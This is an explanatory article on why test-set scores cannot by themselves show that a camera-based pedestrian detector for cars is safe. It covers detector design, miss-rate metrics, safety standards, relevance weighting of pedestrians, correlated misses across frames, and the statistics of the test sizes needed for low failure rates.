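# Why test datasets alone cannot show that a pedestrian detector is safe

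## How a pedestrian detector is built and scored

A pedestrian detector is software that locates people in data from a vehicle's sensors, usually images from a camera behind the windscreen, and draws a rectangular box around each one. Automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes a car when its sensors indicate an imminent collision, depends on such software, and self-driving cars depend on it even more. Most detectors are now deep neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers run a training procedure that adjusts the weights until the network's boxes match boxes that people have drawn on example images, rather than writing rules for recognising a person.

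Developers usually judge a detector on a test set, labelled images that they kept out of training. A detector scores well if it finds nearly all the labelled people and marks few other things as people. The score is evidence, but it is a count of boxes on one set of images, so a claim about safety on the road needs several further assumptions.

### From pixels to boxes

Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, describe a detector that takes a colour street photograph of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels as input. The backbone, which makes up most of the network, converts the photograph into maps of visual features at several scales. Three small output layers then use these maps to predict, for each position in the image, whether a pedestrian's centre lies there, how tall the pedestrian is, and how far to shift the centre for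 an exact fit. The software uses these predictions to build candidate boxes, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1.

Other designs produce the same kind of output in a different way. In a two-stage detector, one part of the network proposes regions that might contain an object and another classifies each region (Braun, Krebs and colleagues, 2018, *The EuroCity Persons Dataset*). One-stage detectors, such as the widely used YOLO family, skip the proposal step.

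The network tends to produce several overlapping candidate boxes for one person. A clean-up step called non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest confidence and deletes its close neighbours. Feifel and colleagues delete a box when its overlap with a higher-confidence box exceeds a set limit. In crowds, this step can delete a correct box, because two heavily overlapping boxes may mark two real people.

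In the last step, the software discards every box whose score falls below a confidence threshold and passes the others to the rest of the car. Lowering the threshold recovers some people who received low scores, but also lets through more boxes around signposts and shadows. Engineers choose the threshold after training, so the same network can be used with a strict or a permissive one.

### Training, validation and test images

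A network with millions of weights can fit its training images very closely, including incidental details of background and lighting, so its score on those images would overstate how well it detects pedestrians in new ones. Developers therefore divide their labelled images into three sets. They adjust the weights on the training set, compare versions and settings on the validation set, and measure the chosen version once on the test set.

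*CityPersons* (Zhang, Benenson and Schiele, 2017) is one of two public datasets used in much of the research on cameras in cars. It has 5,000 daytime images from 27 cities, most of them German, with boxes drawn around some 35,000 people. The images are divided by city, with 2,975 images from 18 cities for training, 500 from three cities for validation, and 1,525 from six cities for testing. No city appears in two sets, so a detector's test score cannot benefit from training on the same streets. The test labels are kept on a server, which scores submitted results. Researchers still use the dataset, for example in *DensePed-Lite* (2026), which presents a detector for crowded scenes.

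The second dataset, EuroCity Persons, is several times larger. Braun and colleagues recorded 53 hours of video in 31 cities across 12 European countries, in all four seasons, and kept every 80th frame without further selection. The dataset contains more than 238,000 labelled people in about 47,300 images, about 7,100 of which were taken at night.

According to Feifel and colleagues, researchers most commonly report CityPersons results on the 500 validation images, not on the hidden test set. Feifel and colleagues saved each network at many points during training, kept the version with the lowest error on the validation images, and then reported its error on the same images, which is likely to be lower than its error on new ones. They also trained every design 11 times, changing only the random starting values of some layers. For one design the average error was 10.5% and the best run 9.6%;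 for another, 9.1% and 8.8%. Reporting only the best run would credit the design with some of this random variation. To avoid tuning and scoring on the same images, *Mean Height Aided Post-Processing for Pedestrian Detection* (2024) set aside 500 random training images for tuning and kept the official validation images for scoring.

### Scoring one image by hand

To score an image, a program has to decide which boxes count as hits. It compares each detected box with each labelled box by their intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

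IoU = area of overlap / area of union

Suppose a label is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector's box is the same size but sits 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, so the IoU is 3,000 / 5,000, or 0.6. With a shift of 20 pixels, it drops to 2,000 / 6,000, or 0.33. The EuroCity Persons scoring rules require an IoU above 0.5, a common choice for pedestrians because their outlines change a lot with posture.

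A detected box that matches a labelled person is a true positive. A box that matches no labelled person is a false positive, and so is a second box on a person already matched by a higher-scoring box. A labelled person without a matching box is a false negative, or miss. Benchmarks also exclude some real pedestrians from the count, such as those below a minimum height.

Now take an invented image with four pedestrians, Anna, Ben, Carla and David. David stands half behind a parked van. After non-maximum suppression the detector has five boxes left:

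| Box | Confidence | Best match | IoU | Result if kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | Anna | 0.82 | true positive |
| 2 | 0.80 | Ben | 0.67 | true positive |
| 3 | 0.60 | Ben again | 0.60 | false positive (duplicate) |
| 4 | 0.40 | Carla | 0.70 | true positive |
| 5 | 0.30 | none (a signpost) | 0 | false positive |

No box covers David. The miss rate at a given threshold is the number of misses divided by the number of labelled pedestrians. False positives per image (FPPI) is the number of false positives divided by the number of images, here one. Both depend on the threshold:

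| Threshold | True positives | Misses | False positives | Miss rate | FPPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 0.35 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 25% | 1 |
| 0.20 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 25% | 2 |

Researchers want a single number for ranking detectors, and the usual one is the log-average miss rate. It takes the miss rate at nine levels of FPPI, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 (one false box in a hundred images) to 1, and averages the logarithms:

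log-average miss rate = exp[(ln m₁ + ln m₂ + … + ln m₉) / 9]

Here m₁ to m₉ are the nine miss rates. If the detector has no result at a required level, the program uses the result at the nearest level below it. In the invented image, the first eight levels, from 0.01 to 0.56, allow no false positives, and the detector's lowest miss rate without a false positive is 50%. The ninth level allows one false positive, which lowers the miss rate to 25%. The result is the ninth root of 0.5⁸ × 0.25, about 46%.

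That 46% is not the miss rate at any threshold in the table, and the same is true of published scores, because the log-average combines nine operating points. A car runs at one threshold, or a few, and the choice can greatly change how many pedestrians it misses. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on EuroCity Persons images containing almost 195,000 pedestrians taller than 60 pixels. ALFNet missed 7.17% of them when every box counted and 60.62% at a threshold of 0.75. Cascade R-CNN's miss rate rose from 1.20% to 10.80%. These figures leave out false positives, so they do not rank the two detectors at an equal rate of false alarms, but they do show that changing the threshold alone can raise a detector's miss rate more than eightfold on the same images.

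The nine levels also allow many false positives for a moving car. Braun and colleagues' camera took 20 frames a second, so even the strictest level, 0.01 false positives per image, amounts to one false box every five seconds, before any later software filters out boxes that appear only briefly.

### Current scores

Most published comparisons use the "reasonable" subset of a test dataset. On CityPersons, this means pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall with no more than 35% of the body hidden. The detector in *Pedestrian Detection based on Visible Guided Occlusion Handling* (Huang, Chiu and Su, 2025) had a log-average miss rate of 7.7% on this subset, the lowest in the paper's comparison. The best earlier detector in that comparison, MTOM, had 8.3%. On heavily occluded pedestrians, who have much of the body hidden, the new detector did worse than MTOM, at 32.0% against 27.1%. *CLIP-Guided Adaptable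 Self-Supervised Learning for Human-Centric Visual Tasks* (2026) reports 9.2% on the reasonable subset and 37.4% on heavily occluded pedestrians for a more general system for analysing images of people.

On EuroCity Persons, the best scores for the reasonable subset are 4.2% by day and 6.6% by night. Both date from March 2020 and will not change, because the dataset's *Detection benchmark* no longer accepts submissions. The detector with the best daytime score got 21.6% on occluded pedestrians.

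Whether 4% or 8% is good enough depends on how the detector is used. Braun and colleagues wrote in 2018 that a correct detection rate of about 90% could be acceptable for driver assistance, where a driver is still watching the road, as long as there were practically no false alarms. They added that performance would have to rise significantly without a driver.

### What "safe" means for a detector

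A system is safe, in the sense used here, when no unreasonable risk remains in its use. The standards do not demand zero risk, and no road vehicle achieves it. Safety is always judged for a stated operational design domain (ODD), meaning the kinds of road, weather, time of day and traffic in which the system is designed to work. A detector for motorways in daylight can fail in a snowbound village at night without being unsafe, so long as the car does not rely on it there.

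The international standard ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing in the car has broken and the software runs as written, but the design is not good enough for the situation. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard's chain of cause and effect for neural networks, using missed stop signs as examples, and lists 14 concerns that can lead to such failures. The same chain applies when a detector misses a pedestrian.

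A car's ODD might include city streets in heavy rain, where a woman steps off the kerb holding an umbrella so low that it covers her head and shoulders. The umbrella's position is the triggering condition, a circumstance in the world that activates an existing weakness. The standard calls this weakness a functional insufficiency. Here, the network gives low confidence to people whose upper bodies are covered, because its training images contained almost none. This leads to an output insufficiency, because no box around the woman passes the threshold. If the planning software therefore treats the lane as empty and the car does not brake, the result is hazardous behaviour.

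The chain can break before the end. A radar may register the woman independently, or the car may already be stopped at a red light. The detector may also mislabel her as a cyclist, which may still make the car stop. Abrecht and colleagues make a similar point about an unfamiliar sign that a network confuses with another sign requiring a stop. A benchmark covers only a short part of this chain, because it counts only the output insufficiencies that its images happen to trigger.

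### From a good score to a safe detector

Abrecht and colleagues give the usual description of risk as exposure times severity: how often something happens, multiplied by how bad it is. Applied to missed pedestrians, that can be written as a sum over all the situations x that occur in the ODD:

risk = Σ p(x) · m(x) · h(x)

Here p(x) is the share of encounters with pedestrians that are of kind x, m(x) is the probability that the detector misses the pedestrian in such an encounter, and h(x) is the harm to expect from a miss. A miss rate from a test set estimates something simpler:

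miss rate ≈ Σ q(x) · m(x)

The shares q(x) describe the test images rather than the road, and the formula no longer includes harm. The formula also treats each threshold separately, whereas the log-average combines several. Comparing the two sums shows that a low miss rate is good evidence of low risk only under five assumptions.

1. The score measures danger. A miss counts the same in the test whether the person is about to step in front of the car or is standing at a bus stop across the street. The score tracks risk only if misses in the test rise and fall with harm on the road.

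2. The images are numerous enough. A test set is a sample, and a miss rate computed from it carries sampling error. The rarer the failures that matter, the more images a developer needs to bound their rate.

3. The images represent the road, so that q(x) is close to p(x). Collecting ten times as many pictures on the same sunny streets reduces sampling error and leaves this problem exactly as it was.

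4. The average conceals no dangerous weakness. If a detector misses 1% of most pedestrians but half of a group that makes up 8% of them, its overall miss rate is still only about 5%. For the people in that group, the figure that counts is 50%.

5. No important case is missing. Where q(x) is zero, the detector's behaviour in situation x has no effect on the score at all, however often it fails there and however severe the consequences.

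## How missed detections relate to collisions

Whether a missed detection leads to a collision depends on where the person is, how fast the car is moving and how long the detector keeps missing them.

### Distant pedestrians and excluded ones

In *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020) describe a car with automatic emergency braking that travels at 30 km/h and fails to detect a pedestrian 500 m away. The miss almost certainly does no harm, because the car needs a minute to get there and can detect the person later. The usual metrics count it the same as missing someone directly in front of the car. Willers and colleagues conclude that a network's score will inevitably understate its safety.

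That conclusion holds only if the detector does better close up than far away and the benchmark counts close pedestrians. The "reasonable" subset of CityPersons leaves out everyone with more than 35% of the body hidden, however close they are. Feifel and colleagues show a scene in which this rule excludes a person standing directly in front of the car, so a detector could miss that person without lowering its score. The rule also excludes many people stepping out from between parked cars, who are partly hidden when early detection would help most.

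*Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories* (Mori, Storms and Peters, 2023) lists exclusions in other benchmarks. KITTI, an older driving dataset, scores detectors only on objects that exceed a minimum height in the image. nuScenes, a dataset recorded with cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner), sets a maximum distance for each type of object and labels only objects that returned at least one radar or lidar point. The Waymo Open Dataset labels objects only within a limited range. These rules sensibly keep very difficult or doubtful labels out of a ranking of detectors, but none of them takes into account whether the car could hit the person.

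### Eight kinds of error

Feifel and colleagues tried to separate dangerous errors from the others. They presented the work at a workshop in Vienna in July 2022 and posted it on the preprint server arXiv in November 2025. Their method uses segmentation labels, which describe individual pixels. The CityPersons images have these labels because they come from the Cityscapes dataset, which includes them. One set gives the type of thing each pixel shows, such as a car or a person, and another shows which person the pixel belongs to.

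The method sorts labelled pedestrians into five categories, each of which defines one kind of miss. It begins by measuring how much of a person's box the person's own pixels fill. Below 60%, the person may be occluded, and the method looks for the cause:

- Environmental occlusion means that things such as cars, signs or plants cover more than 70% of the box. People cut off by the edge of the image also belong here.
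- Crowd occlusion means that other people hide the person. The test compares the person's own pixels with all the person pixels in the box, with a cut-off of one half.
- Ambiguous occlusion means that objects and other people hide the person together. For this category the method relaxes both cut-offs by a quarter.

Everyone else counts as clearly visible, and the method divides them by height in the image. People at least 190 pixels tall are in the foreground, and the others are in the background. That height corresponds to a distance of about 22 m, which Feifel and colleagues calculate for an emergency stop from 30 km/h. The distance consists of 12 m of braking on a slippery road, 4 m travelled during 0.4 seconds of processing, 4 m from the rear axle to the front of the car, and a 2 m margin. At 50 km/h the same formula gives 45 m, so many people in the "background" would already be too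 close for a faster car to stop with the same margin.

The other three categories divide the false positives. A scale error is a box centred on a person but of the wrong size. A localization error is a box that overlaps a person with an IoU of at least 0.25 but is not a scale error. Any remaining false positive is a ghost detection, a box unrelated to any person. In the invented image with Anna, Ben, Carla and David, the box around the signpost is a ghost detection, but the second box on Ben is not. Feifel and colleagues argue that false boxes close to real people disturb a car's driving less than ghost detections do.

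They then calculate a filtered log-average miss rate, which uses the same nine-level average but counts only the pedestrians in one category. A second version also replaces false positives per image with ghosts per image. Because duplicates and badly sized boxes no longer use up the allowance, the detector can run at a lower threshold and miss fewer people. The results below are averages over 11 training runs for each of four backbones, in per cent:

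| Backbone | Reasonable subset | Background | Foreground | Foreground, ghosts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6 | 12.4 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0 | 11.2 | 5.2 | 2.2 |
| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5 | 10.4 | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1 | 9.0 | 3.8 | 1.6 |

The standard score ranks the backbones in the same order as the background score, which is unsurprising because Feifel and colleagues count 1,269 background pedestrians in the validation images and only 348 in the foreground. In the foreground, FPN-ResNet-50 rises from last place to second, and MDLA-UP-34 falls from second to last when only ghosts count as false positives. BGC-HRNet-w32 stays first throughout, so a developer who relied on the standard score would still have picked the backbone with the best average here. But its lead over FPN-ResNet-50 is uncertain because their 95% confidence intervals on the ghost-based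 foreground score overlap (1.2 to 2.0 and 1.2 to 2.5).

Feifel and colleagues also looked for the threshold at which each of the 44 trained detectors missed the fewest foreground pedestrians. At a threshold of 0.01, 37 detectors found all 348, and the other seven missed one each. The number of ghosts varied greatly and had no visible relation to the standard score. A detector with the FPN-ResNet-50 backbone produced the fewest, 0.48 per image, although that backbone has the worst standard score of the four. All the standard scores are far above 0.29%, the miss rate when one of the 348 foreground pedestrians is missed, partly because they average over stricter thresholds that a cautious engineer might never use.

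### Weighting pedestrians by relevance

A pedestrian's height in pixels is a rough proxy for danger, and several groups have used physical measurements instead. In *From Evaluation to Verification*, Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues (2021) placed pedestrians 2 to 120 m away in a driving simulator and reported the greatest distance within which a network detected every pedestrian. For 1,196 simulated pedestrians, this distance was 54 m when a detection required an IoU of 0.15 and 33 m when it required 0.5. Because the measure is not an average, successful detections elsewhere cannot hide a nearby miss. But a single bad label can change the result, and one of the outliers in the experiment came from a badly projected box.

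Distance alone ignores motion. Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safety-Aware Pedestrian Detection in Autonomous Systems*, therefore calculated every place that the car and the pedestrian could each reach as time passes. The earliest moment at which the two areas overlap is a worst-case time to collision. In *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues, 2024), pedestrians in the nuScenes validation images are critical if this time is under 1.7 seconds and they are within 20 m. Only 159 pedestrians, about 2.1%, met both conditions. Two ordinary detectors did much better on them than on the rest:

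| Detector | Misses among critical pedestrians | Misses among non-critical pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 11.9% | 55.9% |
| FCOS | 8.2% | 35.1% |

An overall miss rate would thus make both detectors look much worse than they are near the car, as Willers and colleagues expected. Even so, RetinaNet missed about 19 of the 159 critical pedestrians. Lyssenko and colleagues retrained both detectors with a larger penalty for errors on critical pedestrians, which reduced the misses to 9.4% for RetinaNet and 5.0% for FCOS. With so few critical pedestrians, that means only four or five fewer people were missed.

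Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, likewise found that a detector's evaluation can change a great deal when only relevant objects are counted. Other metrics also account for the severity of a possible collision, including the one in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2020) and the more recent *EPSM* (2025).

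It is difficult to decide which pedestrians are relevant. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger et al., 2026) tested rules for this on simulated accidents. Ordinary time to collision, which extends current movements in a straight line, picked out only 3% of the critical pedestrians. People can stop or turn at once, and someone waiting at the kerb is not on a collision course until they step forward. The paper's own rule allows for a fast walk in any direction and treats everyone on the road ahead, within twice the braking distance, as critical. It found 45% of the critical pedestrians, and 96% of those it picked out were critical. These percentages depend on labels that the researchers generated with their own rules, since no standard definition of a critical pedestrian exists. Even by those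 labels, a score that used the new rule would ignore more than half of the critical pedestrians, which is the same fault as in the "reasonable" subset.

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, measure how hard the car would have to brake because of an error. For a stationary person at distance R, with car speed v and reaction time t, their equations reduce to:

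required braking = v² / [2(R − v·t)]

With the 0.3-second reaction time that Kaul and colleagues use, a car travelling at 30 km/h must brake at only 0.07 m/s² to stop for a pedestrian 500 m away, which a passenger would not notice. The required braking rises to 1.8 m/s² at 22 m and 4.6 m/s² at 10 m. At 6 m it reaches 9.9 m/s², about the limit for an emergency stop on a dry road. The car covers the distance from 22 m to 6 m in less than two seconds, so a miss that begins as a minor error can become a collision if it lasts. Kaul and colleagues examined errors for all kinds of objects on two driving datasets, and between 65% and 93% of them stayed below their thresholds for a critical error. They recommend the metrics for finding errors worth studying, not as a substitute for tests in which the car reacts to what it detects.

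### From single frames to whole encounters

A car has many chances to detect a pedestrian as it approaches. Suppose a detector misses 10% of pedestrians in single frames, and the car must detect a particular person at least once in ten frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the person in all ten is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the misses are fully dependent, so that the detector either finds a person in every frame or never does, the chance is one in ten.

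Real detectors lie somewhere between. In a simple model, the chance of missing the next frame depends only on whether the detector missed the current one. If a miss follows a miss with probability r, the chance of ten misses in a row is 0.1 × r⁹:

| Chance that a miss follows a miss | Chance of missing all ten frames |
|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 1 in 10 billion |
| 50% | about 1 in 5,000 |
| 90% | about 1 in 26 |
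| 100% (fully dependent) | 1 in 10 |

The miss rate per frame is 10% in every row, so a test on single images would give all four detectors the same result. EuroCity Persons cannot distinguish them because it kept only every 80th frame, so its images are at least four seconds apart.

Misses are likely to persist from one frame to the next, because a trained network always gives the same output for the same image, and two frames a twentieth of a second apart are nearly the same image. The woman with the low umbrella still has it over her head in the next frame. (For the same reason, a test set of video frames provides less information than the same number of independent images.) *TRIM* (2026), which presents a monitor for lidar-based detectors, notes that failures often develop gradually, for example as an object becomes more hidden. A monitor that followed the network's internal activity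 over several frames was better at recognising missed objects than a similar one that used a single frame. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), a car drove at 10 mph towards a stop sign partly hidden by a person. The detector detected the sign with high confidence at first but lost it as the car approached, so an early detection does not guarantee later ones.

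A detector can miss a vehicle for a long time without creating danger. Kaul and colleagues describe an extreme case from real driving, in which a detector missed a vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds. The braking required never exceeded 2.4 m/s² because both vehicles slowed down and stopped.

Many systems also require several detections before they react, so that one stray box does not trigger the brakes. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works out what such a rule demands of a detector for "No Entry" signs at airports, which warns pilots who are taxiing towards a restricted area. The system confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least 6 of 12 images, so 7 misses cause a failure. With a miss probability of 0.1 per image and independent misses, the chance of failure is:

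P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) · 0.1ⁱ · 0.9¹²⁻ⁱ, for i = 7 to 12

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 12 images are misses. The chance of failure is about 5 in 100,000, below Pai's target of 20 in 100,000 for each taxi operation. If the misses are fully dependent, the chance is 10%, or 500 times the target.

Pai acknowledges that consecutive images are not independent. He argues that the formula is still suitable for setting requirements, but that engineers cannot use it to verify a finished system and must instead test the system on realistic sequences. A detector could meet the requirement of at most 10% misses per image and still fail the target for whole encounters, and only the test on sequences would reveal the failure.

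### What tracking and a second sensor change

Most systems pass detections to a tracker, software that links boxes from frame to frame and keeps an object for a while after its box disappears. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives an example in which a car approaches a stopped vehicle and the tracker drops the vehicle only after nine consecutive misses. Five more misses lead to a crash. Shorter gaps do no harm in this example, but a frame-by-frame score counts every missed frame, so it understates the safety of a detector whose misses are brief and scattered. A tracker helps least when the detector keeps missing a person from the start, because it can retain only objects that the detector has already found. It can also prolong false detections. Kaul and colleagues describe a tracker that reported a non-existent object ahead of the car for 19 seconds, and the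 braking it called for in that time added up to a speed loss of 26 km/h.

A second or third sensor can detect a pedestrian that the camera misses. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) gives a simplified example in which a car has a camera, a lidar and a radar, and brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. To allow for the limited data, Werling and colleagues estimate the failure probabilities as 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two miss the same pedestrian is about 1.1 in 100,000. Reaching the same estimate by testing only the combined system would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure, a hundred times as many.

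The saving depends on the assumption of independence, which Werling and colleagues make only for a first analysis. If the worse sensors fail in every encounter where a better one fails, two sensors fail together in 2 of 1,002 encounters, about 180 times as often as if they failed independently. Darkness affects a camera much more than a radar or lidar, which emit their own signals, but a parked van can hide a child from all three.

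How much missed detections matter for collisions also depends on the rest of the car. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) compared several ways of running a detector in a simulator, with 465 runs for each, and let the car brake for whatever the detector reported. Braking could not have prevented most of the collisions. Preventable collisions occurred in only 2 to 8 runs per method. They occurred in 2 runs with the method that concentrated the detector on places where an object would change the car's plan, and in 6 when the detector ran on full-resolution images. These numbers are too small to rank the methods by safety, and the paper presents the experiment only as a test of braking behaviour.

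## How many test images a low failure rate requires

Test images, like simulated drives, may produce too few failures to estimate reliably how often the detector will miss people on the road. A good detector may miss only a handful of the pedestrians in even a large test set, or none. For now, we will assume that the pedestrians in the test images are a random sample of those the car will meet, though this is seldom true of real test sets.

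### Passing a test without a miss

Count each labelled pedestrian as one trial, which ends in a detection or a miss. Engineers want to show that the detector misses less than a share α of pedestrians. If the true miss rate were exactly α, the detector would find any one pedestrian with probability 1 − α, and n independent pedestrians in a row with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. With a higher miss rate, such a run would be even less likely. The engineers choose a small number δ, often 5%, and make the test long enough that a detector with miss rate α would pass it with probability δ at most:

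(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − α), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the zero-failure bound:

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

For small α, ln(1 − α) is very close to −α, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so at 95% confidence the bound simplifies to n ≈ 3/α, known as the rule of three.

| Miss rate to rule out | Independent trials without a miss (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
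| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 |

The last row matches a claim of 99.9999% sensitivity, which *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) discusses for systems that detect people on the tracks of driverless trains. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% increases the number of trials by about half, while a tenfold lower miss rate always requires ten times as many.

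A perfect result on a small test set therefore proves little. Most of the detectors that Feifel and colleagues trained could find all 348 foreground pedestrians. Even if those pedestrians were independent trials, finding all of them would rule out only miss rates above 0.86%, or about one pedestrian in 117.

### When the detector misses someone

One miss does not end the test, but it makes the test longer. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, give the general rule. If the detector misses k people, n must be large enough that a detector with miss rate α would miss k or fewer with probability δ at most:

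Σ C(n, j) · αʲ · (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ʲ ≤ δ, for j = 0 to k

Ruling out a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence takes about 3,000 trials with no misses, 4,740 with one, 6,300 with two and 17,000 with ten.

Engineers have to decide the length of the test beforehand. If they plan 3,000 trials but extend the test to 4,740 after seeing one miss, a detector can pass with either no misses in 3,000 trials or one in 4,740. For a detector with a miss rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, this raises the chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

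The short test also rejects many good detectors. One that misses 1 in 2,000 people, half the permitted rate, gets through 3,000 trials without a miss only 22% of the time. Wiesbrock gives a formula for a test that is fair to both sides, where p₀ is the permitted rate and p the rate that the engineers expect:

n ≥ [z₁ · √(p(1 − p)) + z₂ · √(p₀(1 − p₀))]² / (p₀ − p)²

The values z₁ and z₂ set the risks of rejecting a good detector and accepting a bad one, and each is 1.645 for a risk of 5%. With p₀ = 1/1,000 and p = 1/2,000, the formula gives about 31,500 trials, in which the good detector would miss about 16 people. This number of trials is more than ten times the figure from the rule of three and is more realistic for planning.

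### Failure rates for safety-related parts

Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, compare the error rates of image classifiers with the limits that engineers set for other equipment. The International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, grades safety-related parts by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 for the least risky to 4 for the most. A part that acts only occasionally has a limit on failures per use, and a part in continuous operation has a limit on failures per hour. The table adds the failure-free testing that the zero-failure bound would require at 95% confidence:

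| Level | Failures per use | Uses without a failure | Failures per hour | Hours without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 29 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 299 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million |

Goldman and Tsotsos cite a limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per driving hour for road vehicles, but leading image classifiers are wrong on about 1% of the images in a standard benchmark.

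The two figures have different units, and no fixed factor converts one into the other. A camera that takes 20 images a second produces 72,000 an hour. Dividing 10⁻⁸ by 72,000 gives a permitted failure rate of about 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ per image, which would take some 22 trillion independent images to demonstrate. But this calculation treats every missed pedestrian in every image as a dangerous failure, and most such misses are harmless. A more sensible calculation multiplies three quantities:

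dangerous failures per hour = critical encounters per hour × chance of missing the person for too long × chance that nothing else prevents the collision

Suppose that nothing else would prevent a collision if the detector failed. If the car has one critical encounter in 100 hours, a limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour allows the detector to fail in one encounter in a million. If it has one in 10,000 hours, the detector may fail in one encounter in 10,000. The same hourly limit thus requires 3 million test encounters without a failure in the first case and 30,000 in the second. Wiesbrock's risk analysis for trains also starts from the number of people expected on the tracks in a given number of operating hours. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) estimates the mean time between failures (MTBF) by combining the rate of perception errors with the probability of a dangerous situation at each range of speeds. The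 model assumes that misses are equally likely at all speeds, which the paper says may not be true.

The middle quantity can't be calculated from the miss rate in single images either, as the earlier example of ten frames shows. *The missing link* (2021) proposes that a safety case include a "linking expression", a formula that bounds the probability of a dangerous run of errors using the probabilities of single-frame errors. The formula may have to change with the conditions. In a simulation of a car following another vehicle, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that raising the detection rate reduced collisions only until the rate reached about 75%. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect.

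Gottschalk and colleagues estimated how many labelled images it would take to prove directly, without these steps, that a perception system is safer than a human driver. They started from German roads in 2019, where people drove at least 250 million kilometres per fatal accident. Under their most favourable assumptions, which include one image every ten metres and a system ten times safer than people, the proof would require 1.5 trillion labelled images. Labelling them by hand at five minutes per image would alone cost about 1.16 trillion euros, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019.

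### Frames from the same sequence

All these numbers assume independent trials, but most driving datasets come from video, in which the same person appears in frame after frame. Take a test set of 10,000 frames with one pedestrian each, made up of 100 sequences of 100 frames. Let ρ be the correlation between misses in any two frames of a sequence. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if all frames of a sequence have the same outcome. With m frames per sequence, each frame adds its own variance to the total and also shares a fraction ρ of it with m − 1 others. The variance of the measured miss rate is therefore 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent frames. Dividing the number of frames by this factor gives the effective sample size:

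n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

For ρ = 0.5, that is 10,000 / 50.5, or 198.

| Correlation within a sequence | Effective number of frames | Miss rate ruled out if nobody is missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 0.01 | 5,025 | 0.06% |
| 0.1 | 917 | 0.33% |
| 0.5 | 198 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 100 | 3% |

The last column is approximate because the formula describes the variance of an average rather than the chance of a run without misses. Longer recordings hardly increase the effective number. At ρ = 0.5, using 1,000 frames in each of the 100 sequences raises it from 198 to just under 200. A substantial increase requires recordings of other people in other places.

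Engineers rarely know ρ and cannot estimate it from a test without misses, so the cautious choice is to count each sequence as a single trial. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, October 2026) does this for lidar detectors, using KITTI and nuScenes. The study covers cars rather than pedestrians, and wrong detections rather than misses, but the same zero-failure bound applies. Its detector discards any detection whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Patel and Jung chose the threshold under one condition, such as clear weather, and tested whether the average share of wrong detections stayed below a limit under another, such as rain.

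Patel and Jung treated each continuous recording, either a nuScenes scene of about 20 seconds or a KITTI drive, as one independent observation because its frames share the same objects, weather and road. The value of each observation was the share of wrong detections, averaged over the recording's frames. This method may still overstate the number of independent observations, since several nuScenes scenes can come from one longer recording made by the same vehicle on the same day.

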